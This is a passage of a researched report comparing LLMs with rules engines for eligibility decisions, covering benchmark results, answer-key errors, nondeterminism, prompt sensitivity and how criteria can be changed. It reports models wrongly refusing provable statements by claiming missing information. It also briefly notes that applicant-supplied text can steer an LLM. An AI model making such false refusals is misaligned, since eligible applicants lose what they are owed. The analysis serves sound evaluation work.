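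This is good evidence that a plausible correction can make a model worse, and that an organisation should test a new prompt on ineligible applicants as well as on the people it is meant to help. It is weak evidence about prompting in general. As of July 2026, the team had planned but not tried three other methods: showing worked examples, having the model criticise its first answer, and splitting the decision into separate routes.

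The general prompt may also have lowered the models' accuracy by asking for a structured reply with the verdict before the reasoning. Unless a model reasons before it starts its reply, it has to choose "eligible" or "ineligible" before writing any steps, so the written steps cannot help it decide. A prompt that asked for the values of A, B, C and D before the verdict would be a fairer test of what an organisation could achieve.

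### The April replication and twenty harder cases

In April 2026 the researchers ran the spacecraft cases again with the same prompt and the same model names, and added Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not repeated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |

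Sonnet's loss of two cases is small enough to be ordinary variation between runs. The gain for Opus 4.6 is harder to explain that way, because in March it failed the same seven cases in all ten repeats. Simpson and colleagues attribute the change to a silent update, in which a hosted model's behaviour changes while its name stays the same. They could see only the answers, so they could not rule out a change in a default setting. Either way, an organisation that relies on the model can no longer use its March test to judge the system it is using.

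The insurance policy in the test cases never pays to repair a defective part, but it does pay for damage the defect causes elsewhere. It excludes damage done only to reach the defect, unless the project is worth at least £100 million. If the fault was in the design, that damage is covered only when the project is worth at least £500 million. In March, GPT-5.4 got 56 of the 58 cases right. One of its errors was on a project worth exactly £500 million, although it decided the same claim correctly at £800 million. In April, on a set enlarged to 74 cases, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 got every case right. Sonnet 4.6 missed two, and GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, missed nine.

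The original cases no longer separated the best models from the engine, so the team wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right with its reasoning effort set to "low", and 19 at the default setting, which used no extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. With so few cases, a difference of one or two is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Three of the four configurations failed the same case, a claim for damage done to reach a defect on a £200 million project. They approved it because the policy restores this cover for large projects. According to the answer key, an earlier condition blocked the claim because the damage was not a consequence of the defect. These were false approvals, so the models are not always as cautious as they were in March.

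### How far to trust the benchmark

All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which is piloting its engine in UK immigration work. The engine's perfect score in the study was expected, because the researchers defined a correct answer as one that agreed with their own encoded rules, and the engine runs those rules. For the Life in the UK cases, a program calculated the expected answers from the eligibility formula. The test could therefore have detected a software fault but not a misreading of the law.

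The 20 harder cases are somewhat better in this respect, because the author wrote down each expected answer and the reason for it before running the engine, whose answers all matched. Still, one team wrote the policy, the rules and the answers. Lisa Doake, an immigration solicitor, prepared the immigration cases, but a non-lawyer wrote the insurance cases and no insurance professional checked them. Models from two rival companies all approve the claim on the £200 million project. They may share a weakness, as the authors believe, or the wording may be less clear than its author thought.

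The choice of cases also favoured the engine. The team added 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed. This is a reasonable way to study a weakness, but the resulting percentages don't estimate how often a model would be wrong about ordinary applicants. The benchmark also supplied all the facts as clean values, so it didn't test extraction, which the same team included in a separate test on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks.

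Simpson and colleagues have also corrected their own results. An early version of the paper gave GPT-5.3 a score of 3 out of 11 on a set of insurance chains. The test software had cut off some answers and counted them as wrong, and the corrected score was 7. Later versions reported that GPT-5.4 also fell to 7 out of 11 at low reasoning effort. The team could not find a program that reproduced this figure, and the model scored 11 out of 11 when they repeated the test, so they withdrew the finding. Nobody can repeat the GPT-5.3 test because OpenAI has retired the model.

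The paper's cases, prompts and results are public, including a replication that undercut its headline finding. The data support the narrow conclusion that in March 2026 some leading models consistently failed certain three-level chains while another did not, and that most of those failures disappeared within weeks.

### RuleArena and its answer key

Fifteen months before the March 2026 tests, models had done far worse on real rules. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RuleArena*, collected 95 rules on American Airlines baggage fees, player transactions in the NBA basketball league and US income tax, and wrote 816 problems at three levels of difficulty. They put the rules in the prompt and asked for a final answer. These are the percentages of correct answers without a worked example in the prompt:

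| Model | Airline: easy / medium / hard | Tax: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 / 0 / 0 | 42 / 7 / 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 0 / 1 | 32 / 2 / 0 |
| o1-preview | 54 / 37 / 21 | 72 / 28 / 19 |

The models applied most individual rules correctly, but one missed rule is enough to make a total wrong. On the easy airline problems, o1-preview used 89% of the rules that a problem needed, and 97% of its rule applications were correct, yet only 54% of its totals were right.

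The rules that models missed most were usually those that apply only in special circumstances, such as the charges for overweight bags. In one example, a bag qualified for a $200 fee for being too heavy and a $30 fee for being too large. The airline charges only the higher fee, but the model added them and got $230. Models also confused similar rules with different conditions and made arithmetic mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues let the models write and run Python code for the calculations, accuracy rose considerably but remained far from perfect.

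These results are now out of date, and part of the answer key was wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined nine sets of rule problems and found that RuleArena's tax program had left out an instruction. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program kept the negative number. In one problem it carried −1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Models that followed the form were marked wrong. This specification error affected 27 of the 300 tax answers.

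With the key corrected, three small models current in November 2026 did much better than the leading models of 2024:

| Model | Correct with the original key | Correct with the revised key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 of 300 | 261 of 300 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 209 of 300 | 224 of 300 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 of 300 | 220 of 300 |

On the original answer key, o1-preview had averaged about 40% across the three levels, and GPT-6 Luna reached 80%. Luna's answers still differed from the corrected key in 13% of cases, and those of the other two models differed in about a quarter. An organisation that chose a small model to save money would need to know whether it made errors at a similar rate on the organisation's own rules.

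A faulty scoring program can lower a model's score more than the model's own wrong answers do. In a different tax test, the scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. After Xiao and Cai corrected this and a fault in how the scorer handled answers of zero, the same three models went from 8 or 9 correct answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with no change to their output.

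The audit also shows that a reference program can contain errors even when its answer is correct. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) supplies a program for each of its rule problems. Xiao and Cai found that one of these programs counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer, but the two errors cancelled out and the total of $4,000 in exemptions was correct.

Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers run the test. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (August 2026), Nair, Lipka and Daly put the RuleArena rules directly into the prompts of four open-weight models. Without a worked example, the best of them, GPT-OSS 120B, got 38% of the airline problems and 7% of the tax problems right. Replies to the tax problems averaged 28 tokens, which leaves almost no room for written calculation. Because these figures come from older models giving very short answers,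 they don't show how accurate LLMs had become by August 2026.

### Deeper rules and newer models

The spacecraft chain has only three levels of exception. In *Not What You Meant* (September 2026), Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues tested models on 120 generated sets of rules with negations nested eight deep, written as plain sentences. They told each model which of four logical readings of "not" to use, one of them negation as failure. Three-quarters of the sets contained loops, in which a statement depends on its own negation, so most were logically harder than the grant scheme.

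Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 of these questions correctly. The older o4-mini got about 95% right, and three smaller open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the reading. By September, nested exceptions were no longer a general obstacle for the strongest models, at least when the rules were short and regular and the prompt explained how to read "not", which real statutes seldom do.

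Long chains of rules caused more trouble than negation. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested longer chains with no exceptions. The models had to judge whether a statement followed from the rules and facts supplied. Half of the statements did, so guessing would score 50%. Most of the eight models scored close to that on chains of more than ten steps. GPT-5.5 did best, but fell to 67% at 20 steps. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solved even the largest problems, which were about 62,000 tokens long, in half a second.

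As the chains grew longer, several models answered more often that the statement could not be proved. At 22 steps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, usually claiming that something in the prompt was missing. This resembles the false refusals in the spacecraft cases, where the model failed to find an existing route to approval. A benefits system that refuses whenever it cannot find such a route would wrongly refuse some eligible applicants.

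Correct refusals were not always based on the right reason. At 22 steps, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements but identified the missing fact in only 34 of them.

These problems are harder than most eligibility decisions, because every rule in the prompt was needed for the proof and longer chains came with longer prompts. To separate the effects of length and depth, Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept the prompt length fixed and varied the number of steps for four open-weight models. Accuracy fell from 86% with no steps to 68% with ten. The same models had scored 99% on questions with no steps when the prompt was short, so both length and depth reduced accuracy. An organisation could reduce the effect of length by correctly selecting the rules that might apply and giving the model only those.

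*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu et al., October 2026) tested newer models on tasks closer to office work. It used 240 cases in six fields, including tax, procurement and cybersecurity. The facts of each case were spread over several files, and the models could search the files and run code. Even when the researchers supplied the correct rules and the connections between them, the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 60.4 out of 100. When it had to find the rules in the original documents, it scored 55.3. A wrong answer earned nothing, and another LLM graded the reasoning behind each right answer, so these scores are lower than the share of correct answers.

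Average scores on the full task fell from 62.3 for the shallowest sets of rules to 26.4 for the deepest. The subject and the form of the evidence evidently also mattered a great deal. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86 with the rules supplied on tax cases, which involved about 12 rules each and long chains. It scored 25 on cases about the database program PostgreSQL, which had slightly more rules and slightly longer chains.

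In one case from a game, a protective spell worked once and was then used up. GPT-6.1-Sol tracked this, but Qwen3.8-Flash found the same rule and still treated the spell as active, which made its later conclusions wrong. The same error could occur in a benefits scheme with an exception that lapses after one use, such as a single late application allowed per person.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, also found that models had substantial difficulty when rules interact. Their 96 questions each involved five complex rules, some of which contained exceptions, conflicts or priorities. The best of 11 models earned 53.8% of the available marks when the rules came from one source and 50.3% when they came from several. The marks covered the quality of the whole answer, so a model that earned half of them could have reached the right verdict more than half the time.

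The results from April and September suggest that a leading model would usually return the right verdict for a scheme as small as the grant programme, whose facts are already in typed fields. The model's error rate is harder to establish. A model that is wrong 4% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting 68 cases in a row right, but would make 800 wrong decisions across 20,000 applications. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an organisation would need about 3,000 representative test cases without an error. It would have to repeat the test whenever the model might have changed. A rules engine also needs testing to find specification errors, but its results change only when someone edits the rules or the program.

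## Whether the same case gets the same answer

A model with a 1% error rate may get the same 1% of applicants wrong every time, or it may get any applicant wrong about once in a hundred tries. Under the first pattern, a wrongly assessed applicant who applies again gets the same wrong answer, while under the second, two applicants with identical records can get different answers on the same day. Running each test case once doesn't show which pattern the errors follow, so an organisation has to measure consistency as well as accuracy.

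There are four kinds of consistency to measure, and a rules engine does not guarantee all of them either.

| The verdict stays the same | Rules engine | LLM-only design |
|---|---|---|
| over repeated runs | by construction | not guaranteed |
| when the same facts come in other words or another order | depends on extraction | depends on the model |
| between cases that differ only in something irrelevant | if no rule uses it and extraction ignores it | depends on the model |
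| over time | until someone edits the rules or the program | until the model or the software around it changes |

Given the same facts, the same rules and a fixed way of resolving conflicts, an engine fires the same rules in every run. But a clerk or program must first extract those facts from the applicant's wording, and may not convert both "We opened last March" and "we have traded for 12 months" to the number 12. The joint founders' eligibility, for example, depended on which age the clerk entered. If an LLM does the extraction inconsistently, the engine still treats the values it receives as facts.

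Rules G1 to G8 do not include the founder's name, so the engine cannot use it, but the assessor who scores the business plan can see it. Two assessors may also give the same plan different scores, such as 4 and 6. To be fair, an LLM that takes over the scoring should therefore be compared with the assessors, not with the arithmetic in G5.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the variation to rounding.

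Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. A machine that keeps three digits computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The answer can therefore depend on the order of the additions, and an LLM performs a huge number of additions for every token.

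Thinking Machines Lab found that parallel processing is not what causes an LLM to give different answers to the same case. Many engineers had blamed it because the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) can finish in an unpredictable order. But generating text with an LLM normally involves no step in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns identical results.

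The variation comes from batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and to save time its software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. The rounding in one applicant's case therefore depends on how many other requests the server is processing at that moment. The server would give the same output if it received an identical batch, but users can't control which other requests are in the batch.

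Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token they split, and 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while the other eight gave "New York City".

Such a split needs two tokens with almost equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices by a very small model running alone and in a batch of 32. The batch changed 62 of them, and in every one the leading token was at most about 5% more likely than the runner-up. The verdict in a clear-cut refusal is therefore unlikely to change. But a long written answer contains many choices, and one changed token alters the input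 for all the later ones. On school maths problems, 53.8% of the generated texts differed somewhere between running alone and running in a batch.

Most of those differences need not affect the final answer. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the server load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5%. Hosted models can vary more. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* covers five such models on eight tasks, with ten runs at settings meant to prevent variation. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs.

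### The cost of identical output

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

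Other developers soon adopted the method. SGLang, an open-source program for running LLMs, gained a deterministic mode the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode was about 34% slower on average in its faster configurations. In one SGLang test, 50 trials produced 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. vLLM, a similar program, has a batch-invariant mode in beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models on which its developers have checked the mode. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its own model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as negligible.

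The slowdown from deterministic inference depends heavily on the hardware and the workload. When Xin and colleagues ran two models on four GPUs, SGLang's deterministic mode took between 1.6 and 6.3 times as long per token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took between 2.8 and 10.3 times as long. Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which one the software selects. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard mode. An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself can therefore get identical output for identical input with a modest slowdown, if it can install and maintain such a system.

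Customers of hosted models have less control. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* marks the "seed" setting, which was meant to make sampling repeatable, as deprecated and warns that determinism is not guaranteed. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its Ruby library that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Some of its newer models do not allow that setting, so customers cannot switch off the random draw. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores.

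### Changes over time

Batch-invariant kernels keep results the same when server load changes, but not when the software changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results from repeated runs as long as the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format and the division of work between GPUs all stayed the same. Major updates to the kernel libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. Borderline verdicts can therefore change after a routine software update, even if an organisation keeps its own copy of the model and never retrains it.

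Hosted models can also change while their names stay the same, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did between March and April 2026. Cohere offers a seed but warns that updates to a model may invalidate it. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its answers so that customers can monitor changes, and it sells some models under dated names, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". But its reference page lists GPT-6 Astra only under an undated name, and dated versions are eventually shut down. OpenAI has announced that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. A benefit scheme that outlasts its model will have to move to another one, and some borderline applicants will probably get a different answer from it.

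### Wording, order and format

Even a model that always gives the same answer to identical text may answer differently when the same case is worded differently. Two founders with the same business will describe it in different words, and the organisation may reword its own prompt. If a model gives "grant" a probability of 0.51 and "no grant" 0.49, it will choose "grant" every time at temperature 0, but a slightly different sentence in the application could make "no grant" more probable.

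The prompt's format can greatly affect small models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested LLMs as content moderators, either swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" or rewording the policy. The table gives false alarms and misses, in per cent, for three combinations of model and test.

| Model and test | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Policy reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97 / 0 | 33 / 3 | 49 / 1 |
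| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26 / 6 | 4 / 46 | 30 / 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 21 / 0 | 16 / 3 | 24 / 0 |

Gemma's main error with the original letters was flagging acceptable content, but when the letters were swapped, it missed almost half of what it should have flagged. A similar model in the grant scheme might be too strict when "A" means "grant" and too generous when "B" does. Qwen changed much less. All three are small models from 2024, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

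In a separate test on 949 legal questions, Simpson and colleagues compared a larger model, GPT-5.4, with their engine. Where the model fell furthest behind, they attributed the gap mainly to its sensitivity to the prompt's format. They also cite earlier experiments in which accuracy fell when researchers renamed the people in maths problems or added irrelevant clauses.

One possible cause is that models do not convert sentences with the same meaning into the same internal state. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that the models it covered did not group the internal states of such sentences together, and that the template around a question contributed more to the output scores than the question did. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews several studies with similar findings, including effects from the order of multiple-choice options. In one of these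 studies, models' answers were more stable under rewording when the models were more confident. This fits the batching experiments, where only near-ties changed.

An organisation that asks for scores must also choose a scale, such as rating need from 0 to 10, 1 to 5 or −5 to 5. If the scores shift with the scale because the criteria are vague, detailed scoring instructions should reduce the shift. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) sets out to test this hypothesis.

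Some scoring systems give stable results even when the prompt changes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used LLMs to score forecasters' written explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, each on a scale of 0 to 2. The researchers shuffled the patterns, removed their names from the reply format, dropped a request for a short description and reduced the scale to 0 or 1, and the results were stable with both LLMs they tried. Narrow questions with few possible answers may have helped. An organisation could test this by replacing one score for "viability" with several smaller questions, such as whether the founder has a signed contract and whether the plan includes rent.

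### Noise near the funding line

Small variations in scores matter most for applicants near a threshold. The award holder in the grant scheme scores 7, 5 and 4, for a total of 5.8, and the line is at 6.0. Suppose that these are the right scores and that an LLM reproduces them on average, but each one varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. Suppose also that the variations are independent and follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The variance of the total is then the sum of the squared weights:

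0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.38, or about 0.62. The applicant is 0.2 below the line, which is 0.2 / 0.62 = 0.32 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least that much about 37% of the time, so the scheme would fund this applicant in about 37% of runs. Two runs on the same application would disagree 47% of the time. An applicant whose correct total is 7.0 would lose the grant in only about 5% of runs.

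The one-point noise is an assumption, and each organisation would have to measure the noise in its own system. If it were half a point, the applicant at 5.8 would get a grant in 26% of runs. If it were one point but the three scores always rose and fell together, as they might if the model's overall assessment of an application influenced all three, the standard deviation of the combined score would also be one point, and the applicant would get a grant in 42% of runs.

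An organisation can reduce the noise by scoring each application several times and averaging the totals. This divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs, so nine runs cut it to a third, about 0.21, and lower the chance of a mistaken grant to about 16.5%. A majority vote of nine verdicts lowers that chance less, to about 21%, because it doesn't use how far each total was from the threshold.

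Averaging does not remove a systematic error, because every run contains it. Suppose the model also scores need half a point too high on average, perhaps because confident prose raises the score. The average total is then 6.05, just above the line. The table shows how often the scheme would fund this applicant, who should get nothing.

| Runs averaged | Noise only | Noise and a half-point bias on need |
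|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| 9 | 16.5% | 59.6% |
| 25 | 5.2% | 65.7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 79.1% |

With the bias, each additional run makes the wrong decision more likely. Claude Opus 4.6's 70 failed repeats in rule-following are a more extreme example. The only way to find a systematic error is to compare the model's scores with those from another source, such as a panel of assessors.

Batch-invariant software would give the same text the same score every time, but it would not solve this applicant's problem either. The score might still fall above or below the cutoff by chance, and a reworded plan could get a different score.

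### Testing beside the old engine

An organisation that already has a rules engine can test a replacement without risk to applicants. For a trial period, the engine still makes the decisions while the LLM processes the same cases and a log records the LLM's answers. Staff then examine every disagreement.

When the model and the engine disagree, the error may be in the engine's specification. A model that calculated income lawfully would have disagreed with Robodebt's rules constantly. A disagreement can also expose a clerk's typing mistake if the model receives the original application. If the model receives only the typed facts, both systems use the same wrong facts and agree.

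Few ordinary applications are close to a threshold, so testers should add pairs that differ by the smallest possible step. For the first three pairs below, the testers supply scores that total 7.0.

| Facts that stay the same | First version | Second version | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| no award, founder 41, request 30,000 | 23 months of trading | 24 months | no grant, grant |
| no award, 12 months, request 30,000 | founder 30 | founder 29 | no grant, grant |
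| no award, 12 months, founder 27 | request 50,001 | request 50,000 | no grant, grant |
| award, 12 months, founder 27, request 60,000 | scores 7, 5 and 4 | scores 7, 5 and 5 | no grant, grant |

In other pairs, both versions should get the same verdict. Testers can reorder the paragraphs of an application, replace a sentence with one of the same meaning, or change the founder's name. If the model scores the plan, one run of each version is not enough, because two runs on identical text near the line may disagree almost half the time. With the one-point noise from the example and 50 runs of each version, a difference of 0.25 in the average totals would be about twice its standard error. That is reasonable evidence that changing the name affected the score of that application. Testers need many different applications to find out whether the effect is general.

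Repeats also show whether a verdict is stable. If a model returns a minority verdict one time in ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of including it, and 29 runs have a 95% chance. Testers should spread the repeats over busy and quiet hours and use prompts as long as the real ones. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, with batches of 8 or 16, batching affected more than half of a model's token scores at 384 tokens but none at 512, so a test at 512 tokens alone would have missed the problem.

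The organisation should repeat the tests after every change to the model, the prompt or the software that runs them. Since some changes come without notice, it should also run a fixed set of cases on a schedule. An agency that decides 20,000 applications a year and tests weekly could make about 385 decisions with a changed model before it discovered the change. To interpret a retest, the organisation needs to know how many verdicts normally differ between two runs on the same day. If 2% normally differ, a 2% difference from last month's run is not evidence of an update.

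### The rule of three

A model with a perfect test score can still make errors, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on its error rate. If the model is wrong with probability p on each case, it gets all n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After n cases without an error, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

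Simpson and colleagues' main benchmark has 225 cases. If a system makes no errors on them, the upper limit on its error rate is 3/225, or about 1.3%. At that rate, an agency would decide about 267 of 20,000 applications wrongly. One error in the 225 cases would raise the limit to about 2.1%.

The rule requires independent cases. Running 25 applications nine times each gives 225 answers but only 25 cases, so the limit is 12%. Slight variations on one application also count for much less than the same number of separate applications.

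The limit also applies only to applicants like those in the test. If 8 applicants in 1,000 qualify solely through a national award, a random sample of 225 has a 16% chance of containing none of them. A model that always overlooked awards could get a perfect score on such a sample.

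## Changing the criteria and getting the intended change

An organisation will eventually want its system to decide some cases differently. The system is controllable if changing one criterion changes the decisions it should change and no others. A system can fail this test by changing too few decisions, so that applicants who should now qualify are still refused, or by changing decisions unrelated to the edit.

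### Raising the limit from 50,000 to 75,000

Suppose the grant scheme lets young founders request up to 75,000, instead of 50,000, without losing the age exception. In the engine, one number in G4 changes. The change affects only applicants who have no award, have traded for less than 24 months, have a founder under 30 and request more than 50,000 but no more than 75,000, all of whom become eligible.

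A program can prove that nobody else's eligibility changes by running both versions of the rules on every combination of answers. The two limits divide requests into three ranges, and the award, the trading period and the founder's age each have two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. The two versions give different results for exactly one of them.

The organisation can also run both versions on last year's applications and list the people the change would have helped. It can't yet tell how many of them would have got a grant, because assessors score only eligible applicants. The list leaves out founders who asked for exactly 50,000 because of the old limit and would now ask for more.

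Larger rule sets have too many combinations to list. An SMT solver, like the one in Aethis's engine, can instead search for a case on which two versions differ, or show that none exists. The same kind of search finds some mistakes without any test applicants, which programmers call static checking:

- **Contradictions.** The organisation lowers the funding line to 5.5 but edits only G6. An applicant with a total of 5.8 now gets a grant under G6 and no grant under G7.
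- **Gaps.** It raises the line to 6.5 in G7's counterpart, G6, and again forgets G7. An applicant with 6.2 gets no result at all.
- **Unreachable rules.** Someone adds a row at the bottom of the decision table for founders under 30 who request up to 60,000. Under the "first" policy, a higher row already covers them, so the new row never applies.

Static checks can't show that the board agreed on 75,000. A rule that averaged annual income, as Robodebt's did, could pass all of them.

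In an LLM-only design the edit is just as short, but every token in the prompt can influence every verdict, so no procedure lists the affected cases and the organisation has to test a sample. A 27-year-old founder with 12 months of trading and no award should become eligible if they request 60,000 but stay ineligible if they request 80,000. Award holders and firms with 30 months of trading should see no change, but they might if, for example, the higher figure led the model to treat a request for 60,000 as modest and score the business plan more generously.

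Ordinary variation between runs makes small side effects hard to find. Suppose two runs of the old prompt disagree on 2% of applicants whom the edit should not affect, while the old and new prompts disagree on 3%. With 1,000 applicants in each comparison, that is about 20 disagreements against 30, a gap of 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 4,000 in each, the gap is 2.9 standard errors. In a scheme with 20,000 such applicants, the extra percentage point would be 200 people.

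### Instructions, examples and fine-tuning

An organisation can steer an LLM by editing its written instructions, adding worked examples to the prompt, or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on cases with the desired answers.

Written instructions are the quickest to change, but they can affect more than the issue they address, as Simpson and colleagues found when a warning about exception chains led a model to approve ineligible pilots. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious side effect in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They asked models to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision, then repeated the test with the correct probability of illness in the prompt. The added probability changed how the models weighed the possible mistakes, when it should only have corrected their estimates. They acted as if deferring now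 carried a larger penalty. In the grant scheme, telling a model how many similar businesses survive could likewise make it stricter or more lenient, as well as better informed.

Worked examples can show a model how to use a scale. The grader in *Taming Variability* (2025) received a low, a middling and a high example to stop its scores from bunching together. But *Absurd World* (2026) cites research in which models followed the structure of the examples rather than the rule the examples were meant to illustrate. If every refused plan in the grant prompt came from a café, the model might mark down any plan from a café. Examples can also go out of date when the criteria change. A prompt with the new limit of 75,000 might still contain an example in which a young founder loses the exception for requesting 60,000.

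The organisation could edit the limit of 50,000 directly in G4, but nobody can find and edit it among the parameters that fine-tuning changes. To change the limit, the organisation needs new labelled cases and another round of training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that simple fine-tuning, meant to help models combine new premises with their existing knowledge, led them to learn shortcuts or damaged that knowledge.

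Text supplied by an applicant can itself influence an LLM, so the organisation is not the only party that can steer it.

### Adding rules to a long prompt

Policies tend to grow, and models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions increases. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. Each word counted as one instruction, and a program checked the reports. The strongest models were almost perfect up to about 150 words and then declined. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them. Most errors were omissions, and the tendency to miss later words more often than earlier ones was strongest when the list had 150 to 200 words.

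Those limits rose quickly. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes how Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. The newer models included all 500 words, so the company had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a 5,000-word list, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when the list reached around 750.

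Including a word is much simpler than applying a rule. Arize expects its result to hold for other kinds of instruction too, but calls it evidence, not proof. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested a more varied set of instructions. Models wrote a short essay that had to follow between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were the same every time: a range for the word count, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table gives the percentage of essays that met every rule.

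| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

Some of this decline occurs because each added rule is another chance to fail. A model that followed each rule 98% of the time, independently, would meet all of 40 rules in 45% of essays and all of 80 in 20%. By the same all-or-nothing measure, GPT-5.5's 99% on a list of 5,000 words is a failure, because about 50 words are missing.

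When Eliav counted only the five fixed rules, success still collapsed by the time there were 80 rules, although nobody had edited those five. This result matters most for controllability, and arithmetic doesn't explain it. The added rules may have made the five harder to follow, since an essay with dozens of compulsory words is harder to keep within a word count. Eligibility rules don't take up space in this way, so the effect on a benefits prompt could be much smaller. Still, an organisation that adds 50 rules about overseas founders should retest the old rules too.

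The number of rules a model can handle also depends on how often they apply. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

Using a second LLM to check compliance can overstate how often the first one follows its instructions. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada et al., 2025) tested models on up to ten instructions at once and checked each instruction by program. According to Kutomanov's summary, an LLM checker judged that 65.7% of answers followed all ten, compared with 21.3% when checked by program.

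*AGENTIF* (2025), which used realistic prompts for AI agents, also found that performance generally fell as prompts grew longer or contained more constraints. It recommends splitting the task into smaller ones with shorter instructions. The grant scheme has only eight rules, so this is hardly necessary there. A system with thousands of rules, like XCON, would need another component to pick the relevant ones, and any rule that component missed would have no effect.

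### Rules that contradict what the model has learned

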